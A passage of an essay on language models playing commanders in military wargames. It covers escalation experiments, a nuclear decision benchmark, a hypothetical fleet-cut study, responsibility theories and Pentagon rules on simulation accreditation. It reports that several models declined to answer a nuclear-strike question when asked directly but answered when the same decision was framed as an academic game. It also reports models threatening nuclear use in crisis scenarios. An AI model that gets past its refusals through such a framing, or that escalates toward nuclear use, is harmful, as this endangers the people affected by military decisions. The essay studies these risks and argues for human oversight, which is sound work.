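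Fresh runs do not correct bias in the simulation, which League and Dawson liken to a butcher's thumb on the scale. Selection makes the bias worse, because a search through a thousand plans tends to find those that benefit from the simulation's errors. Suppose the AI playing Red never detects tankers that stay close to Red's shore at night. A plan that sends tankers there will rank first in both the search and the fresh runs. To catch the error, the staff needs a different model to play Red, or an officer who knows that Red has a radar on that shore.

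### The case for judging early

A sentence in Red's instructions affects all thousand runs, whereas an umpire who corrects a ruling changes only one. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, measured the effect of such additions in a version of the eight-nation game by Rivera and colleagues, with instructions of about 1,800 words. Adding fewer than 50 words, which asked each player to write down strategies for de-escalation before acting, cut the average escalation score by 57%. Making the model's output less random cut it by 48%, and including a short summary of research on escalation cut it by only 8%. They used a single small model, Mistral 7B, and ten runs per treatment, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

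Designers also have more time than the officers at the Army staff college, who had at most 90 seconds to question each ruling. A design team can debate Red's objective for a month and ask three specialists on Red's navy to review the draft. The team's choices are also recorded, so someone who doubts the result can change one line of Red's instructions and rerun the simulation, which isn't possible with a human admiral who has already played.

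The designer's power over the instructions can also do harm. Elbaum and Panter treat lower escalation as an improvement, but they had no human players to compare with. If real leaders would have escalated, the 50 words Elbaum and Panter added made the game less accurate. A designer who wanted eight escorts to look sufficient could add the same words to Red's instructions, and the change would look like good practice.

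### Situations that nobody planned for

The staff has time to plan the runs but does not know what will happen in them. Once the runs are over, it can only keep the results, discard them or start again, whereas an officer present during a run could have dealt with a surprise when it arose.

Some surprises come from the players. In Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. They think the model was reproducing the historical record. A designer who had written a lasting peace between the two countries would have had no reason to expect the invasion.

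Other surprises come from choices that the designers did not realise they were making. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* describes a game with nine scripted rounds of rising tension, in which a model chooses only the tenth move. Some models became less willing to launch when only the language of the prompt was changed. Staff who work in English would probably not think of the language as a design choice. The wording of the task also mattered. Several of the nine models refused to say whether to launch a nuclear strike when asked directly, but all of them answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

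A country's name can affect the decisions a model makes for it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios and varied which country had to decide. In crises, the models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. The rate also varied by model, from 8% to 23%. Some of the difference between countries may be realistic, since their doctrines differ. But a designer who renames Red while drafting, to avoid offending an ally, may also change how often Red makes nuclear threats.

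To check whether their menus left out answers the models would have preferred, Jensen and colleagues also added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions. On arms control, the original menu had offered only cooperation or refusal. The models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. If the staff gives Red only the options of inspecting ships or letting them pass, Red can't offer free passage in exchange for talks, and the staff may report that Red would not compromise. The missing options usually mattered less than this suggests, since across all the topics at least one of two expert readers matched 28 of the 40 alternatives the models proposed to the answer the model had most often chosen from the original menu.

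### What the selectors see

Panda and Reddie argue that much of a wargame's value lies in how and why players make decisions, and that the discussion afterwards is essential because players can explain those decisions.

AI players write down their reasons, but a large set of runs produces too much text for the selectors to read in full. If each game were as long as Payne's, a thousand runs would produce about 37 million words, which would take more than a year to read full-time. The selectors will therefore work from totals and summaries. If they do read a log, they cannot take it at face value, because, as Chupilkin warns, the players' private reasoning is text produced under instructions and not a direct view of a mental state.

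The selectors also cannot rely on the software to flag its own doubtful decisions. Epstein let a panel of four AI adjudicators answer "not sure", but in 1,511 rulings none of them expressed enough uncertainty to count. The extent of their disagreement about an action also did not predict whether the panel would reverse the rulebook's result.

People may then judge surprising results more strictly than expected ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs end in war, and half of the runs in each group, war and peace, contain a defect, such as a ship that turns too fast. An analyst who applies one standard to every run discards half of each group and still reports a 20% risk of war. An analyst who expects peace, and looks for defects only in the wars, discards 100 runs that are all defective but keeps all 800 peaceful ones. The reported risk falls to 11%.

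The evidence for this tendency in wargaming comes mostly from practitioners' experience. In Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), Moorhouse writes that a Red move people dismiss with "that would never happen" is often among the more useful results of the day, but is lost unless a person writes it down. An overnight batch has no Red player to object when an analyst drops such a move.

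### When the two stages amount to oversight

The staff should set its rules before it sees the results, so that nobody can later change them for a bad reason without leaving a trace. For example, it should decide in advance whether a captain who fires without orders has committed a fault, so that nobody can pick the answer that favours the convoys. It should also decide beforehand how to measure success, how many runs to do and how to choose which runs to read. The staff may still change a rule if something unforeseen turns up, but it should then report the result under both the old rule and the new one.

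Epstein proposes that anyone who uses an AI judge publish a statement of the method, the exact model and settings, any human checks, and how often the judge reverses itself. A game team could write the same statement for its AI players. This takes more discipline than it seems to. When writing one, Epstein had to admit that the experiment did not record the models' exact versions or randomness settings.

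The staff also needs to know which design choices the answer depends on. Testing every combination of two options for each of the eight choices takes 256 set-ups. Changing one choice at a time takes only nine, including the original, but does not test combinations of changes, such as an ambitious objective together with new weapons. A staff short of time could start with Red's objective and the model, given how much both have mattered in experiments, and then test the combinations it has most reason to worry about.

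The staff can also focus their reading on the rulings that a finding depends on. Epstein counted these rulings for each of an exercise's published findings. One finding, that a new generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work, depended on only 15 of 378 rulings, and its count changed every time a judge ruled again. Another depended on 190 and barely changed. In the strait, the 20% risk of war depends heavily on the 200 decisions to fire first. At three minutes each, an officer could read all of them in ten hours and reject those that make no sense. The staff would still need to read a random sample of the other runs to look for faults nobody suspects.

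These steps let people oversee the study but not the decisions made inside it. If the model is sound, that is enough for a question about missile stocks, but not for one that depends on whether Red's admiral would fire on a frigate. Careful reading can show that an AI's reasons are coherent, but not that a person would act on them. Moorhouse prefers to use many AI runs to find the branches that matter and then hold fewer human games on those. The staff could restore twenty runs to the moment before the first shot and have twenty officers play Red from there. If only two officers fire where the AI captains fired every time, the staff should not give the fleet commander the 20% figure as a forecast of what people would do.

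## Who is accountable for what a simulation leads to

Suppose Blue's fleet commander sends real convoys through the strait because a study put the risk of war at 9%, and Red's real captains open fire and kill people. The simulated decisions behind the 9% contributed to those deaths only because people turned them into a percentage, then a recommendation, and finally orders to ships at sea. An inquiry into who is accountable would have to trace those steps back from the orders to the simulation.

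### How results leave the simulation

A wargame can affect real operations through the plans it informs. In May 2022, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, observed a US Navy logistics game with over 200 participants. According to GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), the Navy intended to use the results to plan how to supply a dispersed fleet. Simulation results also influence budgets. Training games shape habits, so an officer who has repeatedly beaten a timid AI opponent may well expect a real opponent to back down.

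An error in a simulation can affect real operations through software, even if no one writes a report. Suppose a program learns in simulation which of Red's boats a frigate should shoot first, and the navy then installs it on real frigates. If the simulated boats always turn back after one loss, the program won't learn to save missiles for a second attack, and it won't advise real captains to save them.

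The Pentagon wants to shorten the path from simulation to use. A strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 from the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, announced seven AI projects, including Ender's Foundry, which is meant to accelerate AI-enabled simulation along with "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops". Neither the memorandum nor the press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, defines these loops. The natural reading is that developers would use simulation results to change weapons and software, commanders would use them in operations, and data from both would go back into the simulation. The name presumably alludes to Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, in which a boy wins a battle he thinks is simulated, then learns that the ships were real.

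Faster feedback can correct errors as well as spread them. If Red's real coastguard boards ships at night and the simulated one never does, weekly data from the strait would soon expose the difference. But the data would not show whether Red's boats keep attacking after one of them sinks, because nobody sinks them in peacetime. Feedback therefore corrects simulated routine behaviour first, while simulated behaviour in battle still depends on the designers' assumptions. A shorter path from result to decision also gives fewer people a chance to object. If a result takes two years to reach the budget, a dozen officials have time to question how it was produced, including who played Red.

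### Accountability, cause and liability

Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences if the explanation is inadequate. An inquiry, a legislature or a superior officer may ask for the explanation, and the consequences can range from a reprimand to loss of command.

A person can cause an outcome without having much to answer for. A clerk who copies an official but incorrect missile range into the database contributes to every error that results, but can easily explain their part in full. A senior officer who never saw the database may find it harder to explain why nobody tested the figure.

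Legal liability is narrower than accountability. In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence but exempts discretionary policy choices, which almost certainly include the size of a fleet. If sailors died because the fleet was too small, their families would probably lose in court, but they could still reasonably demand to know who made the decision and on what evidence.

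### Five escorts instead of eight

Blue's navy keeps eight escorts for the strait. Its head of plans, who has to find savings, sponsors a study of whether five would be enough. A designer writes the scenario and Red's instructions, which include "Avoid heavy losses." A commercial language model plays Red's commanders, other programs play Blue, and a combat simulation calculates the results of the fighting. The team runs the thirty-day campaign 10,000 times with nobody in the loop.

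In 9,900 simulation runs, Red's boats turn back after losing one boat, and five escorts keep the tankers moving. In the other 100, the boats keep attacking until the escorts run out of missiles. The analyst reports that five escorts succeeded in 99% of 10,000 runs, and the navy's commander signs the order to retire three frigates. Three years later, Red's boats attack a real convoy and do not turn back. Blue loses two escorts, four tankers and 212 sailors.

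| | Knew | Could have checked | Could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Next year's budget already counted on the savings | Whether officers playing Red would also turn back | The six-week deadline and the lack of money for human players |
| Designer | Red had an instruction to avoid heavy losses | What Red did without that instruction | The instruction |
| Model supplier | The model often gave way after a setback in general tests | Very little, because nobody had described the study | The warnings to customers, and later versions |
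| Analyst | All 100 failures began when Red kept attacking | The turning point of every failure, in five hours at three minutes each | The summary |
| Commander | Five escorts had succeeded in 99% of 10,000 runs | Who or what had played Red | The order to retire the frigates |

The sponsor was entitled to ask whether a smaller force would be enough. The deadline and the lack of funding are harder to defend, because they ruled out the check most likely to expose the fault, and nobody else on the team could have changed them.

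The designer had a decent reason for the instruction, since real navies try to avoid heavy losses. But the team could have completed a few hundred runs without it overnight, and these would have shown how much the result depended on it. The analyst's 99% was accurate, with a standard error of only a tenth of a percentage point over 10,000 runs. However, the summary left out that every failure had the same cause, so the whole case for five escorts depended on a single behavior of one model.

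Blue could not fairly have demanded that the supplier guarantee the model would fight like the real Red. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) describes such guarantees as impossible for language models, and notes that further training on military data changes how likely the model is to make a given choice but does not ensure it. Blue could have demanded a warning about the model's known tendencies and notice before a new version replaced the one in the study.

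The commander had the most power over what followed, despite knowing the least about the runs. The commander could have asked who played Red, and any naval officer could have evaluated the answer. The commander could also have kept the three frigates in reserve for a year while officers tested the result.

### Where responsibility goes when a machine plays Red

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot always predict what the machines will do. It is unfair to hold people responsible for behaviour they could neither foresee nor control, and the machine cannot be responsible either, so there may be nobody to hold responsible.

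The loss of the convoy resembles such a gap in that nobody told the model to retreat after a single loss, and the supplier could not have predicted that it would do so in this strait. But Matthias's argument is strongest when a machine's behaviour does harm immediately. Here, the AI Red turned back 9,900 times before the navy retired a single ship, so the team had time to observe and test the behaviour. A gap would remain only if the team had made every reasonable check and the real Red had then surprised everyone, which can also happen when people play the games. A path as short as the one planned for Ender's Foundry could widen the gap, because a tool might reach ships before anyone had studied its behaviour.

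Another difficulty is that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this problem in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands* (1980). He was not satisfied with blaming only the person at the top or only the organisation as a whole. He would ask how each official's acts and omissions contributed to the result, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses that official.

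This account fits the frigates better than Matthias's. The designer can say that the analyst should have caught the problem, the analyst can point to the appendix that listed the 100 failures, and the commander can point to the analyst. Adding reviewers may make this worse. If two people check a study and each has a 30% chance of catching the fault, both miss it 49% of the time. If five people check it but each relies on the others, and each person's chance falls to 10%, all five miss it 59% of the time. These figures assume independent checks, and five people reading the same summary would do worse.

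Thompson's questions also show how the five people's excuses differ. The supplier didn't know about the study and wasn't at fault for that. The commander also lacked information, but could have got it by asking one question. An analyst ordered to write a two-page summary is partly excused for leaving things out, but not for leaving out the cause of every failure.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the human operator closest to it, even if that person had little control. She likens the operator to a car's crumple zone, but one that protects the technology and its makers instead of the passengers.

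An out-of-the-loop run has no operator to blame. The analyst is the person closest to the software, but blame may instead fall on the captains of the lost escorts, who were closest to the deaths but had nothing to do with the study. An inquiry could easily spend months on why they fired so many missiles at the first wave, much as the US Navy at first blamed the crew of the *John S. McCain*. Elish's account predicts this error well but does not identify who should answer instead, so an inquiry would still need Thompson's questions.

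### The person who adopts the result

Many officers would reply that the theories overcomplicate the matter, because whoever adopts a result is responsible for adopting it. Commanders have always acted on studies they did not conduct. A captain who runs aground because of an out-of-date chart still has to explain why nobody checked its date. This rule is practical because an inquiry always has someone to question, whatever the software did.

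The counterargument is that a person who has no means of checking the output is responsible in name only. At 9,000 words per run, the 10,000 runs would produce 90 million words, which would take about three years to read full-time. DiNapoli finds the phrase "in the loop" empty, and calling a commander with a two-page summary "responsible" for all of this would be empty in much the same way.

As the rejoinder shows, the commander could not have checked the study by reading the runs. But a commander who gets no good answer about who played Red can still refuse to rely on the result. If refusal is impossible, for instance because the crews have already moved to other ships by the time the summary arrives, the commander is responsible in name only, and most of the accountability belongs to whoever committed the navy to the cut before the evidence existed.

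Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that the question should be settled before a commander sees the result. In Matlin's view, no wargame that uses language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe for a particular use, backed by evidence that others can check. Matlin thinks the proper use of open-ended wargames today is to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions. One of the dangers Matlin lists is "decision laundering", a term that fits the frigate case because a cut the sponsor wanted for financial reasons ended up looking like a finding.

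Matlin's rule seems too strict for results that people can confirm by other means. If an AI Red finds that one sunken freighter would close the channel, Blue's staff can check by measuring the channel, and it doesn't matter how the idea arose. The frigate study had no such confirmation. Its conclusion depended on how Red would behave under fire, so the rule would rightly have required someone to show that the AI Red was a fair guide to that behavior.

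### Which rules apply

The best-known US rule on military autonomy, Directive 3000.09, would not have applied to an American version of the frigate study. The 2023 version covers the development, testing, fielding and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, which must allow appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. A program that plays Red in a study is not a weapon, and retiring a ship is not a use of force. If the navy put the program that learned which boats to shoot into an autonomous weapon, the directive would cover that weapon.

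*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) warns that people debating lethal autonomy may overlook the language models now entering strategic decision-making. In 2023, a US colonel commenting on trials of these models in simulated conflicts said the military could deploy them "in the very near term".

The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) does fit the study, although it never mentions AI. It covers models and simulations that support the department's decisions, and it requires three kinds of check. Verification establishes that a simulation matches its developer's description, for example that Red's program receives its instructions. Validation assesses how accurately the simulation represents the real world for the intended use, including whether Red's boats would turn back. Accreditation officially certifies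 that the simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose, so certification for training captains would not cover a decision to retire frigates.

The department must record the simulation's version, intended use, data sources, assumptions and limitations, as well as who was responsible for the checks and who accepted the simulation for use. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately. On a plain reading, this includes an AI that plays Red, so a service could not approve its choice of opponent on its own.

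The instruction is better suited to validating models of weapons than models of commanders' decisions, because validators can compare a simulated missile with firing tests but have little to compare with an admiral's willingness to lose boats. It doesn't require a record of who wrote the sponsor's question or who decided which runs to report. It also doesn't require human involvement during a run, and mentions "human in the loop events" only as one example of how a model might be used. A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers simulations used in operational and live-fire tests, which would not include a study of fleet size.

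In the January 2026 memorandum, by contrast, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He counts some policies on testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The accreditation instruction is a departmental rule, so the board could presumably waive it, although the memorandum does not single it out. The board could not waive duties under the Federal Records Act, one of the sources the instruction cites for keeping accreditation records.

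Hegseth also wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, but accreditation applies only to a particular version. If checking a new AI Red takes three months and a better model comes out every two months, a team must choose between an old model and an unaccredited one.

The memorandum requires a single accountable leader for each of the seven projects, including Ender's Foundry. But the monthly reports Hegseth orders focus on deployment speed and cycle time, and a leader could do well on both even if Red always turns back in the simulation. Exercises and experiments that do not meaningfully include AI face a funding review, which is a problem if a game without AI is the best check on an automated one. The memorandum does not specify who must approve, watch or check simulated decisions, and no other published US rule from 2026 appears to do so.

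GAO can recommend changes but cannot impose them. Its 2023 review analysed data on games from fiscal years 2017 to 2021, before language models were a realistic choice of player. GAO identified 13 quality principles that defence organisations use in their games, but found that these organisations stored wargame data in systems that do not share it and that no service had standard qualifications for wargamers. The department agreed with all ten recommendations. Three are complete because the Navy, Air Force and Space Force have since set education or qualification standards. The other seven remain open, and as of December 2025 GAO had received no update on them.

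### What each remedy would have caught

Naming an owner for each design choice would have helped with the problem of many hands. The record would show who wrote the instruction "Avoid heavy losses", the reason for it and the date. An inquiry would know whom to ask, and designers who expect such questions might test their instructions more carefully. But the owner needs the authority to change the choice. If the owner is a junior designer who can't refuse the sponsor's wording or delay the study, naming them only makes it easier to blame the wrong person, as Elish would expect.

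Setting the selection rules in advance would have helped with the summary, and it also guards against selection error. The team could have required any cause behind more than half of the failures to appear on the first page. The commander would then have read that five escorts fail if Red keeps attacking.

Publishing a rule also lets outsiders criticise it. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026), which tests software for generating military plans, specifies three ways for the software to choose a plan: take a single random candidate, take the highest-scoring of eight, or use a weighted score that includes agreement with doctrine. Readers can see that the doctrine-based rule may discard a good but unorthodox plan. But no selection rule can recover behaviour that never occurs in any of the runs, so if the AI Red had turned back all 10,000 times, there would have been no failures to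 explain on the first page.

Complete logs would have let the inquiry find the 100 failures years later. The team should also keep the random seeds, the numbers from which software generates its random draws, so that an investigator could repeat a run with the same draws but without Red's instruction. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* gives enough detail to follow how its 50 test scenarios were produced from 10 base seeds and five scenario templates, such as maritime interdiction and humanitarian evacuation.

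Seeds are less reliable for language models that run on a supplier's computers. The supplier may have withdrawn the version used in the study, and even the same version can give a different answer to the same prompt. The navy would need to store every response or keep its own copy of the model. Even perfect logs, like those the Air Force wants for WarMatrix, would have helped in this case only if someone had read them before the frigates were retired.

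An independent rerun would give another team the same question and let that team choose a different model to play Red. Repeating the study with the same model would mostly confirm the 99%. League and Dawson, in War on the Rocks, recommend varying the model's version, supplier and instructions to expose its tendencies. Researchers have also studied how much a single model's answers vary. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) describes itself as the first such analysis of freely written decisions in wargames.

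If the second team's Red kept attacking in 40% of runs, the commander would learn that the answer depends on the model, but not which model is right. If both teams got 99%, the commander would have some reassurance, but both models could contain the same mistake. An outside team may also depend on the sponsor for its next contract. GAO lists independence among the factors that vary between wargame providers, and one of its open recommendations is to assess the risks of relying on external providers.

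The human-played check is the remedy most likely to have saved the frigates. Ten officers could have taken over Red in runs restored to the point just after it lost its first boat. If half of all officers would keep attacking, the chance that all ten turn back is about one in a thousand. If only a tenth would, the chance that every officer turns back is 35% with ten games and 4% with thirty.

Panda and Reddie, also in War on the Rocks, would count only these ten games as wargaming, as would the practitioners who define wargaming as requiring human players. Doubts about simulated decisions are older than language models. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* cites a 1979 argument by Brewer and Blair that computer simulations of crisis decisions may mislead policymakers because computers cannot capture the complexity of real crises.

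Human players also have limits, because Blue's officers are not Red's, and ten officers from one staff college may share a mistaken view of Red. In Gordon, *Pentagon needs to do better job of tracking wargames, report finds*, Becca Wasser of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, advises against relying on wargames alone to argue for a concept or capability, and notes that participants in the same game draw different lessons. For the frigates, the navy could have combined the ten games with a study of how Red's boats behaved in earlier clashes.

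### Pressure from the sponsor

All five remedies assume that the people in charge want a correct answer. *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor* (Downes-Martin, 2014) describes three groups of senior people who are critical to a game's success but can damage its quality: the game director's superiors, the senior players, and the sponsor and their chain of command. Downes-Martin, a research professor at the Naval War College, calls them the "three witches" and reports that they frequently try to influence the design, sometimes during play. Downes-Martin also studies how people can manipulate wargames to deceive decision makers, and how decision makers use them to deceive themselves. CNAS's *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022) similarly complains that many wargames produce reports based on bad data and influenced by institutional and personal bias.

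Some influence from the sponsor is legitimate, because the problem is the sponsor's to solve. Moorhouse writes in Turn Zero that the question a sponsor asks at the first meeting usually isn't the one that matters, and that the real one may emerge later over coffee. A sponsor improves the study by explaining before the runs that the navy must save money, but if the sponsor asks for a milder Red after seeing the first results, the study is no longer a test.

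Automation removes the senior players from the game, but it makes the sponsor's interference easier to hide. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US exercise, Red sank much of Blue's fleet, and the organisers put the ships back into play. An article in War on the Rocks blames leaders without gaming experience who "didn't know what they didn't know", and accuses the organisers of breaking all six of the article's rules for wargame design. Many participants knew that the ships had been put back, and the episode is still notorious. In the frigate study, a sponsor could ask the designer to add one sentence to Red's instructions and rerun the simulation overnight without anyone else knowing.

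Named owners and complete logs would expose this if the records include the sponsor's requests as well as the team's changes. But a sponsor could still commission several studies and circulate only the most convenient one, even if that study has a named owner for every choice, fixed selection rules and perfect logs. Suppose five escorts are too few, but each study has a 20% chance of wrongly finding that they are enough. If the sponsor commissions four independent studies, the chance that at least one supports the cut is 59% (1 − 0.8⁴).

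The obvious defence against selective reporting is a register that lists every study before it begins, so that a commander can ask about those that were not reported. GAO has recommended a similar system, with a master calendar of planned wargames and a requirement for defence organisations to report to it. It proposed the calendar to improve information sharing, but the entries would also show which games never produced a report. The department agreed in 2023, and both recommendations are still open.
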